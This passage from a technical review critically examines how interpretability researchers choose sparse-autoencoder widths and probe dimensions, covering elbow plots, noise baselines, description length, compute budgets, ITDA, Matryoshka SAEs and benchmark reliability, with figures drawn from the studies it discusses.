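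At least one direction passed in 89% of the 1,620 combinations of model, task, layer and concept, and the median number of passing directions was nine. A digit has ten values, and ten averages can differ along at most nine directions, so a count of nine for a digit means that every possible direction passed. Many of these counts may therefore be determined by the number of label values rather than by a property of the models. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, because it keeps the same values.

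Kumar and colleagues also used the Marchenko–Pastur law to check for structure that their method left out. In the addition tasks, the largest eigenvalue outside the probe subspace was on average six to eight times the largest that noise would produce. The activations therefore had plenty of other structure, which a scree plot would have mixed with the structure related to the concept.

#### Control tasks

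A probe with many dimensions can succeed by memorising its inputs. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. In a typical control task, every word receives a random label that it keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can predict the labels in new sentences only by recognising the words. Selectivity is the gap between accuracy on the real task and accuracy on the control task. If extra dimensions raise both accuracies equally, they are probably helping the probe to memorise.

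Control tasks are a stricter test than ordinary shuffled labels, which have no pattern that could carry over to new data. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) uses "control task" for a test with randomised labels or activations, in which accuracy fell to about 50% in every layer. This result rules out an error in the test procedure, but it is weaker evidence against memorisation than a control that gives each word the same random label every time it appears would provide.

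*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) used random structures as a control for the number of dimensions a probe needs. Its probes learn a scaling factor for each direction, and most of these factors shrink to zero during training. For predicting a word's depth, 19 directions did as well as all 1,024 in a lexical hierarchy, and 20 did as well in a tree based on word position. Probes for random structures kept more directions than any of the other probes. The method therefore doesn't return a small number for every task, which makes the result stronger evidence than the plateau in Hewitt and Manning's curve alone.

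#### Held-out accuracy

Researchers also have to choose the dimension on one set of data and measure the probe's accuracy on another. If they try 30 dimensions on one test set and report the best, some will score higher by chance, so the reported accuracy will tend to be too high. In nested cross-validation, they choose the dimension on an inner split of the data and score it on an outer split. When Cho and colleagues compared this with their usual procedure, the AUC differed by 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and 0.026 for GPT-2 Large, so how they selected the dimension had little effect on the results for those models.

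Related examples have to stay on the same side of the split. Cho and colleagues kept all the answers to a question together. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which trains probes to recognise eleven languages, does the same with the translations of each maths problem. It also shuffles the labels five times to estimate chance performance. That is enough for a rough reference, but too few to estimate a 99th percentile.

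Even a careful test may not identify a single best dimension. For GPT-2, the ordinary probe's AUC varied by about 0.04. If the restricted probes' AUC varied by a similar amount, a researcher could distinguish three dimensions from 32 but would struggle to distinguish three from four.

### An accuracy target

A researcher can also decide in advance how much accuracy is enough. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, does this for an image generator whose activations have passed through an SAE with 5,120 latents. The aim is to find a few latents that represent a concept such as "birds", so that changing them removes birds from an image or adds them. ESSI chooses the number as follows:

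1. Generate 25 images of the concept, use a segmentation model to mark where it appears, and hold out a fifth of the images.
2. Rank the latents by how much larger a share of the activity they have on this concept than on others.
3. Train a probe on all the latents to tell patches inside the marked area from patches outside it, and measure its accuracy on the held-out images.
4. Find the smallest number of top-ranked latents, up to 64, whose probe reaches 95% of that accuracy.

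The smaller probe has to reach 95% of the full probe's accuracy, so if the full probe is right 96% of the time, the smaller one has to reach 91.2%. The 95% is a judgement call, but its meaning is clear, and the answer doesn't depend on how anyone draws the plot. Searching beyond 64 latents can't change the answer if a smaller number has already reached the target.

The search in the last step can still go wrong, because ESSI repeatedly halves the range of candidates instead of trying them all, which assumes that accuracy never falls as latents are added. Accuracy did fall in the experiments by Cho and colleagues. Baker therefore records every number of latents tried so that users can check the assumption.

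Plain accuracy can also make the target too easy to meet. If birds fill 20% of the patches, a probe that always predicts "no bird" is right 80% of the time. If the full probe reaches only 84%, the target would be 79.8%, and a probe on a single useless latent could meet it. Setting the target as a share of the full probe's improvement over the 80% baseline would avoid the problem.

Baker also tested how well editing the chosen latents removed a concept. The removal score averages how often the concept disappeared and how often other objects survived. ESSI scored 0.91 when a search set the strength of the edit. SAeUron, an earlier method that chooses the number of latents by generating and scoring images, scored 0.96 but needed about eight times as much computation. When a probe set the strength as well, ESSI scored 0.83 with roughly a nine-thousandth of SAeUron's computation. The two methods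 also differ in how they rank latents and apply edits, so the number of latents may not explain the gap in scores. Still, a probe's accuracy was a fairly good guide to how many latents to edit, and it took little computation to measure.

### What labels make possible

These checks work because a probe's predictions can be compared with labels. If a researcher claims that eight directions are enough to predict whether an answer is correct, new labelled answers can prove the claim wrong. Reconstruction error can't test an SAE's feature count in this way. Measuring it on new activations shows whether the SAE generalises, but a wider SAE can keep reducing the error on those activations too, and nobody has a list of the model's true features to compare with the latents.

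Measuring the chance level also takes much less compute for a probe than for an SAE. Each of the 1,000 shuffles by Kumar and colleagues required only new averages and a matrix decomposition, whereas each reference run for an SAE requires training another one.

However, people often claim more than the outside test can show. The test can show that a given number of directions is enough to predict certain labels on a certain kind of data, which is the "enough for a stated purpose" meaning of a chosen width. Because a probe can predict the same labels from correlated properties, the test can't show that the model has that many directions for the property itself. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, 78% to 91% of concept pairs had probe subspaces that overlapped more than expected by chance.

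To find out which directions a model uses, researchers have to change them and watch the output. Kumar and colleagues replaced the activations inside each probe subspace with their average, which lowered the models' accuracy at arithmetic by 12.6 percentage points on average. Doing the same to at most five directions within each subspace, chosen to fit a simple curve such as a helix, lowered accuracy by 7.7 points. Five or fewer directions had 61% of the effect of the full subspaces, which typically had about nine, and no plot of variance or probe accuracy would have shown this.

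## How published studies have chosen a width

Nobody has tested the elbow rule directly, but papers that explain their choice of SAE width give some idea of how often researchers rely on an elbow and whether it has misled them. The papers below report a sweep or mention a knee or plateau, so they are not a random sample and leave out researchers who copied a width from earlier work.

### Six sweeps

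Three of the studies concern images. *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* (2026) examines small networks that store pictures by mapping pixel coordinates to colours. *ELROND* looks for directions that change what an image generator draws for a fixed prompt. *Med-SegLens* (Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli, 2026) compares networks that outline tumours in brain scans from different groups of patients.

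*Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studies a model of patients' medical records. *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues, 2026) studies speech models. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) trains SAEs to preserve a language model's output instead of its activations.

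| Study | Sizes tried | Evidence about size | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What Cohort INRs Encode and Where to Freeze Them* | 1,024 to 8,192 latents | Reconstruction, live latents, area each latent covers | 4,096 |
| *ELROND* | 2,048 to 65,536 latents | Number of active latents | 2,048 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Expansion factors 8, 16, 32 | Error, explained variance, dead latents | 16 |
| Sainsbury and colleagues | Expansion factors 4, 8, 16 | Explained variance, prediction of death | 8 |
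| Aparin and colleagues | Expansion factors 8, 32 | Error against L0 | 8 |
| Braun and colleagues | Expansion factors up to 100 | Language model's loss against L0 | 60 |

None of the six studies chose its width by finding the sharpest bend in a plot of reconstruction error against width. The more common, looser argument was that a larger SAE brought little improvement, so a smaller one would do. None appears to have repeated its width sweep on noise or on a model with random weights. Some used random controls to test the effects of editing latents, but not to choose a width.

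### Choices that the range settled

Ahmed and colleagues tried three expansion factors and chose the middle one, 16. They report that the smallest gave broad latents that were hard to interpret, while the largest split features and left many more latents dead. The choice is a sensible compromise, but an elbow detector that needs a neighbour on each side could only have returned 16, since the other two values were endpoints.

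Sainsbury and colleagues tried three expansion factors, each with 8, 16 and 32 active latents. They chose an expansion factor of 8 with 16 active latents, which they placed at the "Pareto knee" of the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. This is the only one of their nine combinations for which they tested both smaller and larger values of each setting. The data show diminishing returns, since doubling the active latents from 8 to 16 raised explained variance by 0.177 and doubling them again raised it by 0.091. But three points can't show whether the curve has a knee at 16 or bends gradually throughout.

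*ELROND* chose the smallest width it tried. Its sweep used 50,000 examples for the prompt word "monster" and counted a latent as active if at least one example used it.

| Width | Active latents | Share active | Growth from previous width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73% | – |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54% | 49% |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38% | 41% |
| 16,384 | 4,488 | 27% | 42% |
| 32,768 | 6,523 | 20% | 45% |
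| 65,536 | 9,228 | 14% | 41% |

*ELROND* correctly argues that most of the extra capacity goes unused, but each doubling of the width still adds between 41% and 49% more active latents, with no sign of a plateau. The number of active latents grows roughly as the square root of the width, so the share that is active falls steadily, and choosing the width with the highest share will always select the smallest one tested. If the trend continued at smaller widths, an SAE with 1,024 latents would have nearly all of them active and look even more efficient.

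*ELROND* calls its choice of edit strength reasonable "on a smooth trade-off admitting no sharper criterion". The same description would suit its choice of width.

### Plateaus with other causes

In the study of picture-storing networks, reconstruction stopped improving well before 4,096 latents. For one of the two network types, doubling the width beyond 2,048 improved the reconstructed image by less than half a decibel. Someone following the reconstruction curve might have stopped there. The researchers went further because each latent covered a smaller area of the picture as the width grew, which they call the decisive criterion. That criterion alone would have favoured 8,192, so they also considered how many latents stayed active.

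The latents in the other network type, SIREN, are a clear example of tiling. Each responds to one small region, and together they cover the picture. A position in the picture has only two coordinates, so the number of latents reflects how finely the SAE divides the picture, not how many separate properties the network represents.

In the same sweep, image quality for SIREN barely changed with either width or L0, because the network being studied had itself fitted its picture poorly. The paper warns readers not to interpret this flat curve, which could otherwise look like evidence that 1,024 latents captured everything.

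The data used to train the SAE can also change the curve's direction. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports test error against width for SAEs on two vision models. Error fell consistently with width on COCO, a varied collection of photographs, but rose for two of the three SAE designs on CUB, a collection of bird pictures. The paper suggests that the larger SAEs overfitted CUB's simpler data. The width with the lowest error depended on the pictures as well as the vision model, so it can't be a count of the model's features.

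### Knees in other plots

Sainsbury and colleagues found their knee in a plot of reconstruction against the number of active latents. An early SAE paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), plotted a similar curve by varying the sparsity penalty and found no "bump" or "knee". It treats the smooth curve as some evidence that activations have no single correct decomposition, but says that confirming this would take many more experiments.

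That caution is warranted, because a missing knee is as hard to interpret as a visible one. In the allocation model, the width curve is smooth even when every latent matches one real feature, as long as some features are much more common than others. The sparsity curve could be smooth for a similar reason, since some inputs contain more features than others.

Whether there is an elbow can depend on the choice of measure. In *Squeezing bottlenecks*, Gupta, Banchs and Rosso (2014) trained ordinary autoencoders, which pass each sentence through a narrow layer, and reduced that layer from 100 units to 10. Reconstruction error and the similarity between each sentence and its reconstruction both changed in a nearly straight line. A third measure, of how much the similarities between different sentences had changed, bent at 40 units. Gupta and colleagues used this measure because it had the clearest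 elbow, and took 40 as the critical size below which the network loses structure.

Choosing the one plot out of three that bends makes a spurious elbow more likely. This measure also squares the changes in similarity, and squaring can bend a straight line. If the typical change fell steadily from 0.10 to 0.01 over ten sizes, its square would fall by 0.0019 at the first step and 0.0003 at the last. Squaring could explain part of the difference between the three plots, though it would not by itself put a sharp corner at 40. Gupta and colleagues did not run the procedure on text without structure, so they could not tell how large a bend to expect by chance.

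### Prediction and steering

Whether a poorly justified width does any harm depends on what the researcher uses the SAE for. The clinical study provides the best evidence on prediction, because it reports the result of a task at every width. Sainsbury and colleagues averaged each patient's latent values over the whole medical record and trained a simple classifier to predict death. With 16 active latents, the results were:

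| Expansion factor | Latents | Explained variance | AUC for predicting death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,536 | 0.842 | 0.929 |
| 8 | 3,072 | 0.848 | 0.929 |
| 16 | 6,144 | 0.851 | 0.932 |

Making the SAE four times as wide removed less than 6% of the unexplained variance and raised the AUC by 0.003. The data included only 53 deaths, so an AUC difference that small is probably noise. The AUC was highest at the smallest width with 8 active latents and at the largest width with 32. Any of the three widths would have supported the same conclusion about this task.

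The task was unusually easy, though, because a full record can include events near the end of life, such as orders for comfort care, that nearly reveal the outcome. When Sainsbury and colleagues used only the first year of each record to predict death within three years, the AUC for the latents fell to 0.697, compared with 0.800 for the model's original activations and 0.785 for simple counts of the events in the record. The width sweep covers only the task with full records, so width could matter more when the signal is weaker.

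The number of active latents had a clearer effect. Raising it from 16 to 128 increased the AUC for predicting death from 0.929 to 0.960, so accuracy kept improving well past the supposed knee. But predictions of length of hospital stay got worse, with *R*² (1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average) falling from 0.133 to −0.152. A reconstruction curve could not have shown that the best setting for one task was the worst for the other.

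Steering studies have a similar safeguard, because researchers can see whether an edit works. Aparin and colleagues changed selected latents in the speech recogniser Whisper and reduced its false detections of speech by 70%, with little loss of accuracy on real speech. Ahmed and colleagues used steering to recover performance in 70% of the cases where a tumour-outlining network had failed, while steering random latents had little effect.

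*ELROND* used its directions to restore variety to a faster version of an image generator. For all five concepts it tested, a standard measure of distance between sets of images placed the edited images closer than the unedited ones to the original generator's images. None of the three studies depended on having the best available width, and these results show only that the chosen widths were large enough for the edits to work.

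Braun and colleagues came closest to choosing a width by its effect on the task. They measured how much a language model's loss increased when an SAE's output replaced its activations. For GPT-2 small, the trade-off between this increase and L0 improved with width and was "capping out" at an expansion factor of about 60. They also tried an expansion factor of 100 for the standard SAEs they used as a baseline and saw no noticeable improvement, so a narrow baseline does not explain their new method's advantage. In preliminary work on a much smaller model trained on children's stories, an expansion factor of 5 was enough.

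### Counts and percentages of latents

Claims about the number of latents depend more directly on the width. None of the six studies justifies its width as the number of features in a model, but several report counts or percentages that could change at a different width.

Ahmed and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each group of patients and matched similar latents between them. With an expansion factor of 16, the SAEs for adult and child tumours shared 58.9% of their latents, while those for adult tumours and healthy brains shared 36.1%. If wider SAEs split features differently in different groups, fewer latents would match.

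The amount of data could also affect these percentages. The adult tumour set has 1,251 scans, but the set from sub-Saharan Africa has only 60. A width that suits the first may be too large for the second, which would lower the overlap even if the networks represented the same things. The seed experiments on GPT-2 also showed that SAEs trained on identical activations learn many different latents, so a low percentage alone is not evidence of a difference between patients.

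*ELROND* compares the richness of five concepts partly by counting their live latents, which range from 1,425 for "monster" to 1,880 for "car". Only 2,048 latents were available, so "car" was close to the maximum, and the gap between concepts might be much larger in a wider SAE. The order is also uncertain, because "person" ranks second by live latents but fourth by number of principal components.

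Braun and colleagues report that their method needs fewer features in total. In three SAEs with roughly similar effects on the language model's loss, the standard one had about 26,000 live latents, while their two versions had 22,000 and 15,000. These counts also depend on the training settings, since a larger initial dictionary left more latents alive and a higher learning rate left fewer. The comparison is still useful evidence that their method gives a smaller dictionary for similar performance, but it doesn't show how many features the layer has.

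The clinical study gives a rough idea of how far the number of latents can exceed the number of things they represent. One of its data sets has a vocabulary of 220 tokens, each standing for an event such as a diagnosis or a test result. At the input layer, 45.7% of the SAE's latents responded to only one type of token. If few of the 3,072 latents were dead, that is about 1,400 latents, or more than six for each token in the vocabulary.

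### Searches for rare features

An SAE wide enough for prediction or steering may still be too narrow for finding unusual features, because narrower SAEs tend to miss rare concepts.

This seems most likely to matter for *ELROND*, which aims to help people discover variations they had not thought to ask for. Missing a direction is a more serious loss for them than for someone editing a known property. The SAE for "monster" had 7,731 more active latents at the largest width than at the chosen one. Some may correspond to rare kinds of monster, while others may be duplicates or noise. *ELROND* does not compare the images these latents produce. It finds that the chosen SAE gives more variety than an earlier method, but that does not show whether the extra latents would add any.

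### Whether a spurious elbow has caused an error

No published study appears to trace a wrong conclusion to a spurious elbow in an SAE width sweep. None of the six studies reports a main conclusion that reversed when the width changed. In the clinical study, prediction of death was stable across widths. In the study of picture-storing networks, wider SAEs had more local latents in both types of network. The result of Braun and colleagues' comparison still held with a larger baseline.

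This is only weak evidence that no such errors exist, because researchers rarely repeat their main analysis at several widths. The percentages of shared features in *Med-SegLens* and the counts of live features in *ELROND*, for example, each come from a single width and might change at another.

The closest documented error involves an elbow detector used to choose the number of attention heads in a small transformer. Attention heads are units that work in parallel to relate the words in a text to one another. In *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension*, Boya, Bandaru and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder with 64 hidden dimensions on a language model's activations, sorted the dimensions by variance, and took the elbow of the resulting curve as the number of heads.

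Their first detector looked for the point farthest above the line joining the curve's two ends. But the curve lies below that line, so the detector could return only points at or next to the ends. On all 275 artificial curves tested, it chose one of the first two or last two positions. A corrected version, which looks below the line, found the right answer on all 180 artificial curves that had a real corner. That test doesn't show what the detector does with a curve that bends gradually.

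The original analysis had suggested 10 heads, and the corrected one gave 9.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.6 to 9.8. This interval reflects variation between training runs but not the choice of range. The elbow moved from 34 dimensions to about 5 as the team increased the KL weight, a setting that pushes the autoencoder to leave dimensions unused. They therefore chose the KL weight at the knee of another curve, which plots reconstruction loss against that weight. Applying their rule to shorter versions of their published sweep gives different answers:

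| Largest KL weight included | Weight at the knee | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 13.0 |
| 5 or 6 | 3 | 10.4 |
| 8 (the full sweep) | 4 | 9.2 |

The faulty detector did not lead to a false conclusion about the transformer, because Boya and colleagues tested the 10 heads directly. Across ten training runs, models with 10 heads averaged 82.1% accuracy at judging the sentiment of sentences, and models with 32 heads averaged 82.0%. At recognising paraphrases, the averages were 70.5% and 70.4%. Ten heads were therefore enough, but the team tested no smaller number, so the experiment can't show whether accuracy starts to fall near the elbow or whether 4 heads would have done just as well.

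## Other rules for choosing a width

An elbow plot can't show how much error an extra latent must remove to justify adding it. Other rules base that threshold on something outside the plot, such as message length, a computing budget or task performance.

### Counting bits

Under the description length rule, the best SAE is the one that compresses activations into the shortest message. A sender and a receiver both have the decoder, and for each activation the sender transmits which latents are active, their values, and a correction for the remaining error. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) applied this idea to dictionaries long before anyone trained SAEs on language models.

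Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, give a simple upper bound for the part of the message that describes the latents:

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 n)$$

Each active latent needs *B* bits for its value and log₂ *n* bits to identify it among *n* latents. With 32 active latents, a width of 1,024 and 7 bits per value, the total is 32 × (7 + 10) = 544 bits. Doubling the width adds one bit per active latent, or 32 bits. The wider SAE is therefore worthwhile only if it shortens the correction by more than 32 bits.

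The length of the correction depends on how much error the receiver can tolerate. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) starts from a standard formula that assigns ½ log₂(λ/δ) bits to each direction in which the variance of the error, λ, exceeds a tolerance, δ, and none to the others.

The eight GPT-2 small SAEs that Bussmann and Leask trained show how this works as a rule for choosing a width. They had about 43 active latents, so each doubling adds about 43 bits to the message. If the error is above the tolerance in all 768 dimensions, a doubling has to remove about 7.5% of it to offset those bits. Every doubling up to 49,152 latents removed at least that much, but the last one removed only 5%, so the message is shortest at 49,152 latents.

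Unlike the elbow, this answer would stay the same if the sweep continued to larger widths with even smaller savings. But it depends heavily on the tolerance. The shortest message is at 12,288 latents if only three quarters of the dimensions need correcting, and at about 3,072 if half do.

The tolerance therefore needs its own justification. Fel and colleagues found one by degrading the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, until its performance on three tasks dropped. Image classification and segmentation hardly got worse until explained variance fell below about 80%, while depth estimation needed about 90%.

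#### Anthropic's search for a measure

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) reports an early success with a related measure, an estimate of the total information in a dictionary and its latent values. The team projected sparse vectors into 32 dimensions, learned dictionaries of different sizes from the projected vectors, and plotted error against total information. The curve "bounced" at the dictionary size that matched the true number of factors. The team thought similar bounces in real data would be significant evidence of real features.

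Later that year, the team tried an information measure on a one-layer transformer and found it unsatisfactory, because total information did not generally correspond to how interpretable the latents seemed or how sparsely they activated. Some runs with hundreds of active latents but low reconstruction error had less total information than sparser runs. The team went back to using several signals, including reading the latents by hand and counting how many were live.

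#### Description length at a fixed error

Ayonrinde and colleagues keep a dense SAE from winning on reconstruction alone by fixing the error in advance:

1. Choose the largest acceptable error.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and sparsities that all meet it.
3. Round the latent values as coarsely as the error limit allows.
4. Calculate the length of the message from how often each rounded value occurs.
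5. Choose the SAE with the shortest message.

In a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, while very wide and sparse ones learned something close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest message learned pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is appealing, but nobody knows the true number of features in handwritten digits, so it does not show that choosing the SAE with the shortest message finds that number.

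They also calculate that a published GPT-2 SAE, with 65 of its 25,000 latents active, needs 1,405 bits per token, while a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens needs 13,993. The second figure multiplies two terms that their formula adds. Adding them gives about 2,006 bits, which makes the SAE's advantage much smaller. The SAE's figure also leaves out the bits needed to correct for the 7% of variance the SAE doesn't explain. If that correction took more than about 600 bits, which is less than one bit per dimension, the dictionary of sequences would need fewer bits than the SAE.

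#### When the shortest message has the wrong latents

Description length can penalize extra latents for combinations of features. Suppose two independent features are each present in 10% of inputs. Identifying which are present takes 0.938 bits per input with one latent for each feature, and 0.954 bits with three latents, one each for the first feature alone, the second alone and both together. Description length therefore favors the two-latent SAE, although the three-latent one has a lower L0 (0.19 instead of 0.20).

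If the features usually occur together, the three latents take fewer bits than the two. When both features are present in 9% of inputs and each is present alone in 1%, the three latents take only 0.598 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues see this as a useful criterion for when splitting is worthwhile. The criterion may well be useful for compression, but here it favors three latents for data that has only two features.

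The rule also gives the wrong count for the earlier example of three shapes and five colours. If all combinations are equally common, eight latents for the separate properties need 6.4 bits per input, while 15 latents for combinations such as "green circle" need 5.3. The combinations need fewer bits because the method encodes each latent separately, so it can't use the fact that a circle is never also a square. Counting the decoder's bits would penalise the seven extra latents, but the sender transmits the decoder only once, so it adds a negligible number of bits per input on a large data set.

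Later work has not settled whether the rule can choose a width for a large language model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) explored a description-length test in *SAEBench* but did not include it among the benchmark's eight measures. Fel and colleagues held the width fixed in each comparison and used description length to choose how many directions to group into one unit. For their clearest design, the message was shortest with two to four directions per group. The minima were shallow, so they trust the general trend more than any exact number.

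*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) applies a similar penalty during training for using a dictionary entry at all. This avoids training a separate dictionary for every candidate width, but the researcher still has to choose the size of the penalty relative to the error.

### The best width for a computing budget

A wider SAE takes more compute per training step, so a researcher with a fixed compute budget has to trade width against the number of training steps. In 2024, Anthropic described how to choose both together. Training compute is roughly proportional to width times the number of steps. For each budget, the team looked for the combination with the lowest loss, and they suggest using the trend from small budgets to plan larger runs.

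The Llama sweep by Koriagin and colleagues shows the trade-off. The table compares pairs of SAEs that used about the same compute, measured as latents times training tokens.

| Latents × tokens | Narrower, 1.28 billion tokens | Wider, 640 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 21 trillion | 16k latents: 0.653 | 32k latents: 0.680 |
| 42 trillion | 32k latents: 0.681 | 64k latents: 0.700 |
| 84 trillion | 64k latents: 0.703 | 128k latents: 0.711 |

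The wider SAE explains more variance in every pair, but going wider does not always help. An SAE with 128k latents, trained on only 128 million tokens, used about a fifth less compute than the pair in the first row and explained 0.673 of the variance, less than the 32k SAE.

The best width in the table doubles each time the budget doubles, even though the layer is the same. A simple model explains why the best width depends on the budget. Suppose the error has one part that falls with width as *n*^(−*u*) and another that falls with training time as *T*^(−*v*). If the budget *C* equals *n* × *T*, setting the derivative of the total error to zero gives

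$$n_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\,v/(u+v)}$$

If the two exponents are equal, the rule makes the SAE ten times as wide when compute increases a hundredfold. The number of features in the layer has not changed, so the rule can't be used to estimate that number. It can only be used to choose an efficient width for a given compute budget, and it can't determine how large that budget should be.

The calculation leaves out the compute needed to run the language model and collect activations. When that compute is large, the best choice shifts toward wider SAEs trained on fewer tokens. Anthropic also warns that the loss is an imperfect guide to how useful the latents are, and that losses under different sparsity penalties are not comparable. A researcher could therefore use a compute budget efficiently and still get an SAE that is poor for the intended analysis.

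### An error limit for each activation

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, set an error threshold τ instead of a width. Their method starts with a small dictionary of common activations and approximates each new activation using a fixed number of entries, chosen one at a time as in Matching Pursuit SAEs. If the final squared error exceeds τ, the method adds the new activation to the dictionary.

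ITDA adds an entry whenever it reconstructs a single activation badly enough, so it could pick up rare concepts that barely affect the average error. For the same reason, it also adds entries for activations that are merely unusual.

The threshold determines the width, but the width is still not a count of features. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, so there are no separate features to count, and the method can use only one entry at a time, with a positive or negative value. With τ at 0.01, an entry covers points within 5.7 degrees of its line, so the finished dictionary has between 16 and 31 entries, depending on the order of the data. With τ at 0.0025, it has between 32 and 62.

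ITDA's main advantage is speed. Building a dictionary for a layer of GPT-2 small took about 8 minutes, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE. This made it practical to use ITDA on Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. On two Pythia models, ITDA generally preserved the language model's performance better than the original SAE design but worse than TopK. On Gemma 2 2B, it did substantially worse than SAEs.

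Leask and colleagues cut the dictionaries to a fixed size for those comparisons. The results therefore show how well the entries work at a given width, but not whether the threshold gives a good width.

### Training several widths at once

Matryoshka SAEs, which came up in the synthetic tests, reduce the harm from choosing too large a width. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct each activation by themselves, and so did the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720. The training loss adds up the errors at all five sizes:

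$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2$$

Here *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents. If the "animal" latent is in the first group and the "dog" latent is in a later one, the first group has to represent dogs without the dog latent. Training therefore favors keeping the animal latent active on dogs, which discourages absorption.

With 40 active latents, the absorption score improved from 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE to 0.05 for a Matryoshka SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed an average of one latent to recognise a word's first letter, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. But it explained slightly less of the variance (70% rather than 72%) and took about 50% longer to train.

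Researchers can also use the first groups of latents in a Matryoshka SAE as smaller SAEs, so a single training run gives a curve across widths. Each larger size adds new latents to the old ones, as principal components do. Bussmann and colleagues compared five nested sizes, from 2,304 to 36,864 latents, with separately trained SAEs of the same widths and sparsities. The separate SAEs explained more variance, but their advantage in preserving the language model's performance shrank as the Matryoshka SAE used more of its groups. An elbow in the Matryoshka curve would still need a comparison with noise.

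Nested training mostly replaces the choice of width with a choice of groups. With three groups instead of five, the SAE preserved the language model's performance better but had more absorption. With ten, absorption fell slightly, but performance and the scores for automatic descriptions got much worse. Giving larger groups more weight in the loss also helped performance but increased absorption. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that the exact number of groups is not critical, which seems fair for general use, but someone still has to choose the groups and the total width.

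Nested training does not guarantee the right features either. In the crowded synthetic data of Korznikov and colleagues, Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none of the equally common features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested groups may not contain the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, whose synthetic benchmark favoured Matryoshka SAEs, found that the design did worse at low L0, which they attribute to dead latents.

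### Known concepts and downstream tasks

For a researcher with a particular use in mind, the most direct rule is to try several widths and choose the one that works best. Karvonen and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing more than 200 SAEs of seven designs at widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. Their results depend on which measure they used.

| Measure | Effect of a larger width |
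|---|---|
| Language model's performance with reconstructed activations | Generally better |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions of latents | Generally better |
| Absorption | Worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka |
| Removing an unwanted correlation | Worse for most designs, generally better for Matryoshka |

The last measure starts with a classifier that relies on gender to predict a person's profession. Researchers remove the latents most associated with gender and check whether the classifier improves. If the SAE has split gender across many latents, removing a few leaves much of the gender information in place.

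No width is best on all four measures, and Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining their measures into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. They trained every width for the same number of steps, so some of the harm from larger widths could come from too little training, although the wider SAEs used more compute.

A later audit weakens part of this evidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) repeated the tests with different random seeds, tracked the scores during training, and compared some of them with known features in synthetic data. The score for removing unwanted correlations often got worse as an SAE trained, and when many latents were removed, it was negatively correlated with the recovery of true features. Worse scores at larger widths on this measure may therefore be poor evidence that the latents are worse. The audit did not cover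 absorption, so that result is unaffected.

Noise also makes it hard to choose between similar widths. One measure checks whether removing latents for one class leaves the other classes unaffected. With 50 latents removed, its average score was 0.094, and two single scores had to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. On the best test, a set of 113 probing tasks, a difference of only 0.004 was reliable when the probe used one latent.

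Chanin then compared four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, training each with three seeds. Only seven of 34 scores differed between the versions by more than chance would explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. The experiment didn't vary the width, but it suggests that researchers will struggle to distinguish neighbouring widths with benchmarks unless they train several SAEs at each width. Reconstruction error is the steadiest measurement available, which may help explain why researchers keep using it even when it isn't enough to make the right choice.

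An SAE can score poorly even when its width is right. Choi and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on synthetic data with equally common features, always setting the width to the true number of features. The average similarity between latents and features was 0.98 with about 3,000 features, 0.81 with 6,000 and 0.18 with 12,000. Random directions would score roughly 0.14, so the largest SAE had learned almost nothing about the features. Their own method, which solves for the latent values of each input during training, recovered the features almost perfectly at every size. In that case, changing the training method would help far more than changing the width.

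Testing an SAE for known concepts can show that it is too narrow for those concepts, but can't determine the total number of features. For a specific task, a sensible rule is to choose the smallest width whose score is within the measured noise of the best score, then report the result on data not used to make the choice.

### Matching the rule to the purpose

The table compares the rules under the three meanings of a chosen width. The number of dead latents and the agreement between seeds are useful checks on any of these choices, but both depend on training as well as width.

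| Rule | Number of features | Enough for a purpose | Efficient use of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow in the reconstruction curve | Unreliable, and often depends on the range tested | Only if the task levels off at the same width | A rough place to stop |
| Description length | Worked on simple synthetic data but can favour combinations of features | Suitable if the task sets the error tolerance | Measures message length, not training cost |
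| Lowest loss for a budget | No, because the width grows with the budget | Only if the loss tracks the task | Designed for this |
| ITDA's error limit | No, because the width depends on the limit | Suitable if the task sets the limit | Very cheap, with weaker reconstruction |
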